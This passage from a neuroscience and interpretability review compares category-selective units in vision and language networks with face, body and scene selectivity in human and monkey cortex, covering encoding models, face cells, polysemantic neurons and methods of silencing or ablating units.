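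The gap remained when Dipani and Ratan Murty changed the analysis. They varied the selection cut-off from a t-value of 3 to one of 11 and compared the units with five further brain regions. They also replaced the localizer's grey photographs with frames from colour videos. The two localizers picked out very different sets of units, whereas in people different localizers find much the same region. Finally, they dropped the localizer and chose, for each voxel, the unit that had tracked it best on 485 other photographs. The median gap was still 0.22 to 0.26 for average responses and 0.50 to 0.68 for patterns.

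### Predicting the brain without the selective units

Selective units might still carry the information that makes a network useful for predicting brain activity. Researchers make such predictions with an encoding model, which estimates each voxel's response as a weighted sum of unit activations. They fit the weights on some images and test the model on others.

Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted encoding models using all the units in a layer, all except the selective ones, or only the selective ones. Leaving out the selective units hardly affected predictions for the FFA, EBA or PPA, while using only those units made predictions substantially worse. The selective units were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the whole layer's accuracy.

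The finding that face units are not necessary is weaker evidence than it looks. A layer can contain tens of thousands of units, many of them correlated, so a formula can often recover the same information from other units when the face units are left out. This shows that information about faces is spread widely through the layer, as the researchers conclude. It does not show that the face units lack that information, or that the network could perform its own task without them. Experimenters test the network's need for face units by ablating them.

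Although selective units are not sufficient to explain the brain's responses, they can partly predict them. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, predicted responses to the same 515 photographs using only the selective units of a self-supervised AlexNet. They allowed only positive weights and pushed most weights to zero, so that the response of a face-selective voxel had to be predicted by adding up the responses of a few face units. The predictions correlated 0.58 with the responses of one part of the FFA and 0.69 with those of the PPA, but only 0.48 with those of the EBA and 0.28 with those of a word-selective region. If negative weights were allowed, scene units could also predict responses in face regions, so an encoding model with unrestricted weights can make a network look more like the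 brain than its individual units are.

### Animal faces, bare limbs and people in scenes

A correlation does not identify the pictures responsible for a mismatch. Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for them in one person and one network, wrote down what the most divergent pictures had in common, and tested those hunches on seven other people, ten networks and 350 new images. Some hunches failed, including one about human and animal bodies. Three held up:

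- **Faces.** The FFA responded about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones. Face units in networks responded much more to human faces.
- **Bodies.** Body units in networks were highly sensitive to whether limbs were visible or covered. The EBA was much less so, which suggests that the units rely heavily on surface cues such as exposed skin.
- **Scenes.** People in a scene strongly reduced the response of the PPA. They had a smaller effect on the scene units.

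The researchers connect all three to the localizer images. They think the units respond to the particular cues that happened to mark a category in those images, while the brain's preferences carry over to new pictures. This fits their finding that changing the localizer changes the units. It explains the scene result less naturally, because there it was the brain that behaved unexpectedly.

### Why both studies can be right

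Dipani and Ratan Murty tested animal faces differently from Janini and Cichy, who counted them among their networks' successes, so the two results only seem to contradict each other. Janini and Cichy asked whether face units respond more to animal faces than to objects, while Dipani and Ratan Murty asked whether the units respond as much to animal faces as to human ones. Suppose a set of units responds at 10 to human faces, 5 to animal faces and 2 to objects, while the FFA responds at 10, 9 and 2. These units would pass Janini and Cichy's test but fail Dipani and Ratan Murty's.

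Averaging has a larger effect on the overall correlations. Think of the response to a picture as the sum of a part that depends on its condition and a part that depends on the individual picture. Let the two systems agree perfectly about conditions and not at all about individual pictures, and let B and W be the variances of the two parts. The expected correlation is then

single pictures: B / (B + W)
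averages of n pictures: B / (B + W/n)

If B and W are equal, the correlation is 0.5 over single pictures and 0.99 over averages of 100 pictures. The same two systems would therefore look much more alike in a study that averaged over pictures than in one that did not, and both results would be correct. Real networks and brains will not fit this model exactly, but most of Janini and Cichy's conditions contained 100 or more images, so their profiles provide little information about differences between individual pictures.

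The choice of pictures also matters. A high correlation is easier to reach with a set that ranges from isolated faces to circles, wood grain and concert halls, because the conditions differ so much. None of the 40 conditions compared scenes with and without people, so the scene units were not tested on that difference. This may partly explain why scene units came out so much better than face units in one study but not in the other. The two studies also used different networks and selection rules.

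Even without these differences, the two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A correlation of 0.73 is well below the reliability of 0.985, and Janini and Cichy list the failures behind that gap. They judge the networks by how many known effects appear, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty judge them by whether they could pass for another human brain. Current networks do well by the first standard but fail the second, which is harder. The second standard is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use a face unit as a stand-in for the FFA, because it covers pictures that nobody chose in advance.

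### Visual features or meaning

If networks and brains share coarse preferences but differ in detail, they may be using different properties of the pictures. Van Dyck and Dobs (2026) tested this in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, presented at the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. They examined three people's responses to hundreds of object categories, far more than a localizer contains. They ranked the categories by how selectively each engaged the cortex, then did the same for networks. The two rankings agreed only moderately.

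Van Dyck and Dobs next tried to predict each category's place in the ranking from properties that people use when judging objects. A few properties, mostly about meaning, were enough for the cortex, while the networks required more properties, most of them visual. They conclude that the visual cortex prioritizes categories that matter in life, whereas networks prioritize categories that look distinctive. The sample was only three people, although each contributed responses to a very wide range of objects.

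*Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci, 2025) reports a similar result for body parts and tools. The study used a network whose units sit on a simulated sheet, with training that encourages neighbours to respond alike. Such networks develop clusters of selective units, somewhat like brain regions, but these clusters were less selective than the brain's. The normalised difference index was 0.44 in the network and 0.56 in the brain for bodies, 0.41 and 0.57 for hands, and 0.25 and 0.42 for tools. When the pictures were turned into texforms, the body and hand units kept some of their preference, which suggests that it rests partly on local texture, while the tool units lost nearly all of theirs. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a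 newer network of this kind with 339 face-selective units, whose d-prime for faces was a modest 0.36.

If the brain's selectivity depends more on meaning, training a network on language might make it more like the brain. In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) took a ResNet-50 that already classified photographs and trained it to also produce a numerical representation of language for each image. In the network's last stage, the share of face-selective units rose from 2.0% to 7.0%, body units from 1.3% to 5.3%, place units from 0.8% to 3.1%, and word units from 1.2% to 6.3%.

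There were more selective units, but they were less selective on average and spread more evenly across positions in the feature maps. Lu and Wang found the same pattern in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. They interpret it as a shift from sharp visual detectors to broader tuning based more on meaning. Language therefore appears to strengthen category selectivity if we only count selective units, but to weaken it if we only measure their average selectivity.

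Lu and Wang did not compare their networks with brain data, so the shift could be toward the brain's form of selectivity or away from it. One hint that it is toward the brain's form is that Dipani and Ratan Murty's best-matching network, SigLIP2, also learns from images paired with text. But SigLIP2 differs from most of the other networks in architecture and training data too, and its match still fell well short of the agreement between people.

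### Face units in networks that have learned nothing

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reported that selective units can arise without training, contrary to the assumption behind all these comparisons. The researchers gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. An average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other images (p < 0.001).

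Chance alone cannot easily explain that number, since a threshold of 0.001 would let through about 43 of 43,264 units. The units also responded less when the researchers scrambled the parts of a face, and they responded more strongly to faces in four sets of face images not used to select them. A simple classifier using only the face units could tell faces from other things almost as well as one using the whole layer. Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring in a newborn's visual system could supply a first, rough preference for faces. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extended the approach to nine kinds of object, such as monitors, beds and chairs, and again found selective units.

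Three later studies found that such units in untrained networks did not reliably keep their selectivity on new images. Prince and colleagues ran a localizer on an untrained AlexNet, and 14.6% of the units in one late layer counted as selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. On a second set of images, in colour and with different objects, the untrained units lost their preferences. Janini and Cichy found the same with an untrained ResNet-50. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks, and none met their strict cut-off for faces, bodies and scenes. With a looser cut-off they found some selective units, but these did not consistently keep their preference on new images.

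The disagreement comes largely from what each group changed between selection and test. Baek and colleagues used four new image sets, all of faces. A unit that responds to a pale oval with dark spots would prefer nearly any face to flowers and chairs, and would pass. The later studies also changed the other categories and the style of the pictures, so such a unit could fail in many more ways. Random filters respond to shapes, and faces have a simple and fairly uniform shape. Baek and colleagues found support for this in their own data. Only 39 of 1,000 object classes had selective units in untrained networks, and classes whose images produced very similar responses in the network tended to have more of these units.

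Which units count as face-selective depends on the measure used. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared four common measures of face selectivity. One labelled up to 20% of the units in a trained network face-selective, while the other three labelled at most 3%. From the middle layers onward, the measures agreed with one another less in an untrained network than in a trained one.

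On the evidence so far, randomly initialized networks contain units with a crude preference for face-like shapes, but they need training to develop a preference that holds across image sets. Baek and colleagues' proposal about newborns could still be right, since it requires only a crude preference.

### General learning or learning about faces

A network that becomes face-selective without training aimed at faces bears on an older dispute over whether the selectivity of the FFA and PPA comes from particular tasks or from general visual learning. *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain* (Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) notes that it is hard to test in humans whether exposure to natural images is enough. This is easier to test in a network because the experimenter controls all of its visual input.

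Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, used this control to remove faces altogether. They screened ImageNet with face-detection software and then with two human raters, who discarded every picture containing a human or primate face, a cartoon face or a face-like artefact. An AlexNet trained on the remaining 662,619 images still developed face-selective channels (feature maps that respond most to faces), though they were less selective than those in a normal AlexNet. After the researchers retrained its final layers on face photographs, it could also tell 133 people apart slightly better than the normal network could. Features learned from other objects can evidently be combined to represent faces.

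A public reviewer of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* objected that a single network with only a few face-selective channels was too little evidence, and that the channels' preference for faces might not hold on standard localizer images. The published version includes five more face-deprived networks and a test on those images. In a compatible result, Baek and colleagues found that face selectivity weakened when they trained a network on images without recognisable faces and strengthened when they added face photographs to ImageNet. Monkeys raised without seeing faces are a rough biological parallel. They can still distinguish faces from objects, but brain scans found only weak and variable face-selective activity.

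Prince and colleagues compared general and face-specific learning. They trained an AlexNet to recognise 3,372 people, and after they fitted a simple classifier, it recognised new identities with about 84% accuracy. Its features predicted activity in the FFA with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the face units of the network that had learned from varied images without labels. For activity patterns, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.47. A network trained only on faces is never trained to distinguish faces from other objects, such as chairs, and that distinction accounts for much of the FFA's response to everyday photographs.

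This result does not show that face-specific learning is unimportant, because the 515 photographs were not designed to test differences between one face and another. Networks trained only on objects do poorly at telling faces apart, and training on faces brings a network's representations closer to human judgements of which faces look alike. However, networks trained on objects predict recordings from face cells in monkeys better than face-trained networks do, even for large sets of faces.

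Janini and Cichy claim only that general learning is sufficient for many of the known effects, not that it is the only possible source, because they tested no network with face-specific or scene-specific training. They also distinguish how a preference arises from what it is for, since the FFA could acquire its tuning through general learning and still serve the recognition of people. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* similarly presents networks that learn this way as proof of what can be learned from images, not as models of the brain. Dipani and Ratan Murty's results limit even the claim of sufficiency, because no network so far has acquired the fine-grained tuning that human brains share.

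Some of what the networks lack may not come from images. Peelen and Downing (2017), in *Category Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, question whether these regions should be explained purely as parts of a system for recognising objects. The FFA is connected to areas involved in social life, and the PPA to areas involved in navigation. Researchers have also found category-selective areas, including ones for faces, in people blind from birth, and learning from images cannot explain selectivity in those people.

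Prince and colleagues predict that a network trained on a rich enough set of images, containing both many kinds of object and many individual faces, would learn to tell people apart without any task devoted to faces. If it did, and its face units also matched the FFA's responses to individual faces, the case for face-specific learning would be much weaker. They describe this as an open question.

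## What selective cells and units respond to besides their category

A neuron counts as a "face cell" if it fires more to faces than to some other set of pictures. This test does not show which property of a face makes the cell fire, or what else has that property, so the cell may not be a face detector despite its name. Face cells in monkeys also fire to clocks, fruit and single eyes, though usually less than to faces.

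### Images that drive face cells without looking like faces

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues recorded individual neurons in monkeys viewing images made by a generative network. An algorithm used each neuron's responses to create the next round of images, searching for ones that activated the neuron strongly. The final images activated face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did.

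One cell fired 26 spikes a second above its background rate for human faces and 4 below it for other objects. Images evolved for this cell raised its firing by 64 spikes a second. When people described one of these images in a single word, they most often answered "face" (19%) or "monkey" (16%), but this image was unusually face-like. Across all 39 images evolved for face cells, only 4% of answers were "face" and 14% were "monkey". The image generator's crude style does not explain why so few people answered "face", because they usually answered "face", "man" or "woman" when the researchers used it to imitate photographs of faces.

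The images evolved for face cells still had something to do with faces, since people called images evolved for other neurons "monkey" only 3% of the time. Natural photographs that people rated as more face-like evoked stronger responses from face cells. But the images evolved for these cells evoked some of the highest firing rates despite their low ratings. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that tend to accompany faces.

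However, features at one spot in the picture cannot fully explain these responses. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells in two monkeys viewing complex scenes also responded to the place where a face should be, given the body, even when something else was there.

### Predicting face selectivity from other objects

If a preference for faces comes from general visual features, a cell's responses to non-face objects should predict how strongly it prefers faces. A Harvard laboratory found that they do. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) then applied the laboratory's method to everyday objects in which people see a face. They recorded from 371 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of eight monkeys, and each site picked up spikes from several neighbouring cells rather than one.

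The researchers built an encoding model for each site from the features, f, that a convolutional network trained to classify photographs extracted from each picture. With weights c, the predicted response is

r = c · f

They fitted the weights only on pictures of 40 assorted objects and 100 control objects of the same kinds as those in the illusory-face pictures. None of these pictures contained a real or illusory face. They then used the model to predict how much more each site would respond to the 100 illusory faces than to the controls. The predicted preferences correlated 0.71 with the measured ones in the central part of inferotemporal cortex and 0.76 in the anterior part. They also correlated with the sites' preference for real faces, at 0.68 and 0.56 respectively.

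The network's training photographs included some faces, though, which may have shaped its features. Those faces probably aren't the whole explanation, because the networks trained on ImageNet without faces still developed face-selective channels.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what the cells respond to in an illusory face by cutting the pictures into quarters and shuffling them. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10, so people depend on the arrangement. Face-selective sites in the central region kept 37% of their preference for illusory faces, and those in the anterior region kept 57%.

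The researchers then showed the quarters one at a time and added up the responses. The quarters with the "eyes" were enough to produce 75% of the original preference in the central region and 78% in the anterior region. People gave these quarters an average rating of only 1.1, since an egg yolk shown on its own no longer looks like an eye.

Shuffling also weakened the preference for these pictures at sites that were not face-selective. In the anterior region, the preference weakened about as much at these sites as at face-selective ones, so the loss is not evidence that face-selective sites are especially sensitive to the layout of a face. In the central region, face-selective sites lost more, so the layout may play some part.

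Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people. The cells were from monkeys and the ratings were from humans, and nobody knows whether monkeys see faces in these objects. The mismatch could therefore reflect a difference between the two species rather than one between face cells and perception.

### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

An encoding model of this kind gives each cell one fixed set of weights, which defines a direction in the space of features called the cell's preferred axis. The further a picture lies along this axis, the more the cell should fire. In 2017 Chang and Tsao found that a single axis predicted each face cell's responses to different faces very well. On the general view of face processing, the same axis should also predict the cell's responses to everything else. On the specific view, the brain first detects a face and then analyses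 it with processes reserved for faces.

According to Caltech's *Fixed or flexible*, Tsao's group began its next project by asking whether a model trained only on non-face objects could predict how a face cell responds to faces. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reported the answer in March 2026. The researchers recorded from two face patches (clusters of face-selective cells) in three monkeys. In the main experiment, they showed the monkeys 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects, and described each picture by 60 features derived from a late layer of AlexNet.

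For each cell, they fitted one axis to the responses to objects and another to the responses to faces, then tested both axes on 100 held-out objects and 100 held-out faces. They kept 151 cells for which both axes had some predictive power. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the feature space where faces lie, but the face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis could predict a cell's responses to the other category.

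The researchers refitted the two axes in 20-millisecond windows to see when they separated. The face axis was aligned with the object axis between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, then turned away from it in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of the cells, the face axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions of the feature space, while the object axis hardly changed.

As a simplified example of a reversal, suppose a cell responds only to roundness, and objects score 0 to 5 for roundness while faces score 6 to 10. At first the cell's response equals the score, so the roundest face evokes 10 and the least round evokes 6. After the switch, its response to a face is 20 minus the score, so the same two faces evoke 10 and 14. The cell responds more strongly to faces than to objects throughout, but its ranking of the faces has reversed. An experimenter who averaged the two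 periods would get 10 for both faces and conclude that roundness made no difference.

The cells also became sensitive to more facial features, such as the distance between the eyes. Decoders trained on early responses could not reconstruct faces from late responses, and decoders trained on late responses could not reconstruct them from early ones. Early responses identified individual faces better with only a few cells, while late responses did better with more cells. This fits the idea that the early code separates faces from other things and the late code separates one face from another.

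Response strength does not trigger the switch. The code changed for some degraded faces that evoked only weak responses, but not for animal bodies without visible faces, even though the bodies evoked stronger responses than some faces did.

### What the two sides gain

The early response, in which face cells respond to faces as they do to any other object, supports the general view. That view can also explain the Harvard results. If a cell's object axis points towards faces, its responses to objects will predict how much it prefers faces overall. They need not predict which faces it prefers, and after the switch they do not. Sharma and colleagues averaged responses over 150 milliseconds, so their study could not separate the periods before and after the switch.

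The late response supports the specific view, because only faces changed the code in the face patches. Illusory faces had a weaker effect than real ones, so they may not reliably show how the cells handle real faces after the switch. But the mechanism may not be unique to faces. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axis for the pictures they preferred, though less strongly and less consistently.

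In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Shahab Bakhtiari suggests that the two sides of the debate had been looking at the same thing at different times. Another psychologist, Johannes Fahrenfort, doubts that the switch has to be from detecting faces to telling them apart, and thinks it could reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. The recordings don't rule this out, because the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen. The decoding results show that late responses contain more information about identity, but not that the monkeys used it.

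AlexNet and similar networks could not have revealed the switch, because they process a picture in a single pass and each unit produces one value for it. A unit might rank faces and objects by different features, but it cannot rank the same faces one way and then the other. When the researchers analysed 126 face-selective AlexNet units in the same way as the cells, the face and object axes were correlated. The correlation shows that the fitting procedure does not create the separation, but it is not independent evidence about networks. The feature space came from the same layer as the units, which guaranteed each unit a single axis.

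A network whose units influence one another over several time steps can change its code. The researchers built a simple one in which units inhibited their neighbours, and its axes reversed. They favour a similar local mechanism in the brain, partly because of the timing. The reversal came later in the more advanced of the two face patches, so that patch cannot have caused the reversal in the other. Tsao told The Transmitter that the group did not yet have conclusive evidence.

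### The lower half of the range

Researchers usually label a cell by the pictures that evoke its strongest responses. Such a label leaves out a lot if the cell is active at rest, because pictures can lower its firing as well as raise it. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects in words for neurons in monkey V1, the first cortical stage of vision, and V4, an intermediate stage.

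The researchers used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the responses of individual recorded neurons, to estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest, then condensed each set into a short description. They instructed it to use concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form" with a bright highlight, instead of "an eye".

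To test a description, the researchers had an image generator draw new pictures from it. They adjusted each picture's position, size and rotation, and used the twin to predict the neuron's response. A description of what raises the response passed if its best picture scored above 95% of natural photographs, and a description of what reduces it passed if its best picture scored below 95% of them. Random photographs, adjusted in the same way, served as the control.

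| Area and description | Neurons | Passed | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, raises the response | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, reduces the response | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, raises the response | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, reduces the response | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The V1 descriptions mostly concerned the angle, spacing and contrast of edges, while the V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. Lad and colleagues can only speculate about why the response-reducing descriptions worked less well in V1. Many different pictures may produce a weak response in a V1 neuron, and one description may not cover them all. An exact angle or spacing is also hard to specify in words or with an image generator.

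The lower half matters because of how these neurons combine features. Add a resting rate b to the earlier model:

r = b + c · f

A picture raises the response when c · f is positive and lowers it when c · f is negative. A label based on the strongest responses describes only the positive end of the axis. Suppose two neurons both fire most to eye-like shapes, but stripes silence one and plain surfaces silence the other. Both would get the label "eye-like", although they respond differently to most pictures, which contain no eyes. For a neuron that is nearly silent at rest, this kind of label leaves out little, because the response can hardly fall. Lad and colleagues put about a fifth of their neurons in this group and tested only the positive end for them.

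The same problem arises in networks when units can take negative values. In Llama-3.1-8B, rules that counted only positive activations missed the "English" neurons that mattered.

The high pass rates in V4 apply only to the 52% of recorded neurons whose responses the twin could already predict fairly well. No monkey saw the generated pictures, so the results also depend on the twin accurately predicting responses to them. Every stage relied on ImageNet or on models trained on similar photographs, so the descriptions may work less well for other kinds of image.

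The short descriptions also miss much of what distinguishes one neuron from another, even though they can be good enough to produce an effective picture. The researchers calculated how similar each pair of V4 neurons was from the neurons' activity, from a vision network's representation of the photographs that activated them most, and from the short descriptions. The similarities from neural activity correlated 0.52 with those from the network and 0.36 with those from the descriptions. In V1, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.23.

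### Polysemantic neurons in language models

A face cell that also fires to clocks may be responding to one feature that faces and clocks share. Many neurons in language models are harder to explain this way because they respond to several kinds of text that appear to have nothing in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to one coherent thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons may occur because a model has more features to represent than neurons.

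In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for monosemantic neurons by comparing models that different groups had trained separately. They recorded the activations of MLP neurons in pairs of similar-sized models on the same set of about 10 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in the other with the most correlated activations. If two neurons were each other's best match, they called the pair "Rosetta neurons". The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

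Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but they made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend. The same was true of trained models when the researchers scrambled the correspondence between the two models' inputs, leaving only about 20 to 100 pairs.

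To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues treat training as the division of a limited budget. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s(r) measure how cleanly one neuron isolates that feature. The network then maximises

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature a little better helps less if the neuron is already clean. At the best allocation, a little more budget brings the same gain for every isolated feature, and so

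s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off rank r₀. Features beyond the cut-off get no clean neuron and remain mixed together. Fitting this into the budget makes r₀ grow as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

The formula also implies that s(r) rises with model size for any feature that is already isolated. Rosetta neurons should therefore become more selective as models grow, while the other neurons remain mixed. This prediction is a better test of the theory than the growth in the number of Rosetta neurons, because the theory was designed to explain that growth.

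The measurements agree with the prediction, though none directly measures how selectively neurons respond. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. A neuron scored highly if its output aligned with the vectors for a few tokens much more than with the rest. In the Pythia models, the average score of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. This score describes what a neuron writes to the residual stream, so a neuron could score highly and still respond to many unrelated kinds of text.

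For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. But the top 20 images show only a tiny part of a neuron's responses, and AlexNet's supposed butterfly detector would have done well on this test.

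Rosetta neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more often to specialised text. The researchers took the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and compared how common each type of text was in those passages and in the dataset. As models grew, code and mathematics became more over-represented, while general prose and conversation declined. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

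Dravid and colleagues tested a Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B well beyond its strongest responses. The neuron had responded to JavaScript in one dataset, and they used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a different collection, which contained several programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's activation and kept the highest until they had 16 million tokens, about as much JavaScript as the collection contained. The selection scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that were selected.

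A non-Rosetta neuron that had also responded to JavaScript in the first dataset scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. It seems to respond to web-programming syntax more broadly. Both neurons could have been labelled "JavaScript neurons" from the first dataset, but the label predicted the behaviour of only one on new code. A single pair of neurons does not show how often labels fail for either group.

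## Suppressing selective units in vision networks and in visual cortex

A neuron can respond reliably to JavaScript, or to faces, without affecting what the system does. To test whether it has an effect, experimenters have to change its activity and see how performance changes. Neuroscientists have done this to face cells with drugs, light and electric current, and AI researchers do it by overwriting activations. These interventions differ in how much activity they remove and what they replace it with, which affects how to interpret the results.

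### Ways to silence tissue

Some of the evidence comes from accidental damage. A stroke or injury on the underside of the temporal lobe, on both sides or only on the right, can leave a person unable to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, point out that such injuries often extend beyond face regions into neighbouring cortex and white matter, the fibres that connect brain areas. This makes it hard to tell which loss caused the problem. The brain may also reorganise before anyone tests the patient.

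Cooling a patch of cortex stops its cells from signalling until the tissue warms up, so an experimenter can compare the same animal with the patch active and inactive. An injection of muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory chemical, silences a region about 3 mm across. Both methods affect every cell within reach, whatever it responds to. They also act slowly, so the animal may lose motivation or find another way to do the task.

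Light-controlled silencing, a form of optogenetics, is much faster. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the neurons, and the protein makes them less likely to fire when a laser shines on them. The experimenter can silence cells for a fraction of a second on some trials but not others. The silencing is often partial, though, and at some sites it pushes firing below the normal background rate. The light might also affect the tissue by heating it.

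Electrical stimulation, unlike suppression, makes cells fire. The current drives the cells near an electrode together, regardless of what each one prefers, in a pattern that no picture would produce. This can disrupt the normal response, and it can also produce an experience of its own. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulating one face-selective site changed face-selective activity elsewhere, even in the opposite hemisphere. *Playing the electric light orchestra* suggests that the later visual areas work with complex patterns that a single electrode cannot easily reproduce, so a site may be important even if the patient notices nothing when it is stimulated.

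### Ways to overwrite a unit

In a network, suppression leaves the weights and the other units in the same layer exactly as they were. If a unit has activation a and contributes a · v to the next layer, replacing a with a′ changes that contribution by

(a′ − a) · v

The choice of a′ makes a large difference. Suppose a unit has an activation of 7 for a picture of a face and 5 for a picture of a house, and averages 6 over all pictures. The network is looking at the face:

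| Replacement | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −7 |
| Average over all pictures | 6 | −1 |
| Value for the house | 5 | −2 |
| Multiplication by −1 | −7 | −14 |

Only 1 of the 7 distinguishes the face from an average picture. Setting the unit to zero also removes the other 6, a constant contribution that the later layers adjusted to during training. A drop in performance could come entirely from that loss, even if the network didn't use the unit's preference for faces.

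Replacing a unit's activation with its average can also mislead. A unit that outputs 0 for nine of every ten pictures and 10 for the other has an average of 1, a value it may never produce on its own. This may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that replacing units with their averages damaged an image network more than replacing them with zero. The paper also warns that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value can drastically harm performance.

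Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another input keeps it within the unit's normal range but introduces information about that input. If the network then mistakes a face for a house, the cause may be false evidence for a house rather than missing evidence for a face. The replacement value may also combine with the other units' activations in a way that never occurs naturally. Multiplying the activation by a negative number departs furthest from normal operation. In a ReLU network, this produces negative activations, which never normally occur, so the resulting damage shows that later layers are sensitive to the unit but not how much they normally depend on it. Researchers face the same choice of how to alter activations when they suppress units in language models.

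### Silencing face cells in monkeys

Face cells might detect faces without helping to tell them apart, since a cell that fires equally to every face carries no information about how faces differ. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo tested this by suppressing clusters of face cells with light and with the drug muscimol (*Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, 2015).

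The researchers trained two monkeys to report, with an eye movement, whether a computer-generated face was male or female. Each face appeared for a tenth of a second to the left or right of where the monkey was looking, and the researchers set the difficulty to keep accuracy between 85% and 95%. Recordings from 353 sites in inferotemporal cortex revealed a cluster, about 3 by 4 mm, where cells strongly preferred faces. The researchers called a site face-selective if its average d-prime for faces against other objects was at least 1. In each of 40 sessions, they silenced a region about 1 mm across on half of the trials.

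The light removed a median of 33% of the spikes that pictures evoked. At 17 face-selective sites, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, the side to which these cells respond most. Guessing would give 50%, so the drop was about a twentieth of the monkeys' margin over chance. At 23 less selective sites, accuracy fell by 0.35 points, which was not significant, even though the light suppressed those cells about as much. Shining the laser before injecting the virus had no detectable effect, so heating does not explain the result.

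Muscimol had an effect of 5.5 points, measured as the difference in accuracy between the two sides of the visual field. Afraz and colleagues compare this with the 2.0 points for light, which was measured differently. Light slightly raised accuracy on the unaffected side, though not significantly, so its effect by the muscimol measure was about 3 points. Muscimol injected at least 2 mm outside the face cluster had no detectable effect.

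These losses are small, but even removing or cooling much larger parts of inferotemporal cortex typically reduces performance by only 10 to 15%. Other cells probably carry some of the same information. The tasks in those older experiments may also have been too easy to need this part of the brain.

The experiment leaves open why face-selective sites matter. Across 16 small regions, accuracy fell more where cells were more face-selective (a correlation of 0.57), but also where their activity better distinguished male faces from female ones (0.60). One explanation is that a later stage can compare faces only after face cells have detected one. Afraz and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that any visual task relies on the cells whose activity carries readable information about it. Their data fit both, because face selectivity and information about gender tended to occur in the same places.

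If the simpler explanation is right, silencing face-selective sites should also impair some tasks that involve other objects. Afraz and colleagues did not test any such tasks. They showed that these sites matter more than their neighbours for one face task, but not that they matter only for faces.

### Stimulating face regions in patients

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and doctors can then pass current through the electrodes to map what the tissue does. Rangarajan and colleagues studied ten such patients, five with electrodes over the left fusiform gyrus (the fold of cortex that contains the FFA) and five over the right. The patients looked at people and objects in the room and described any changes.

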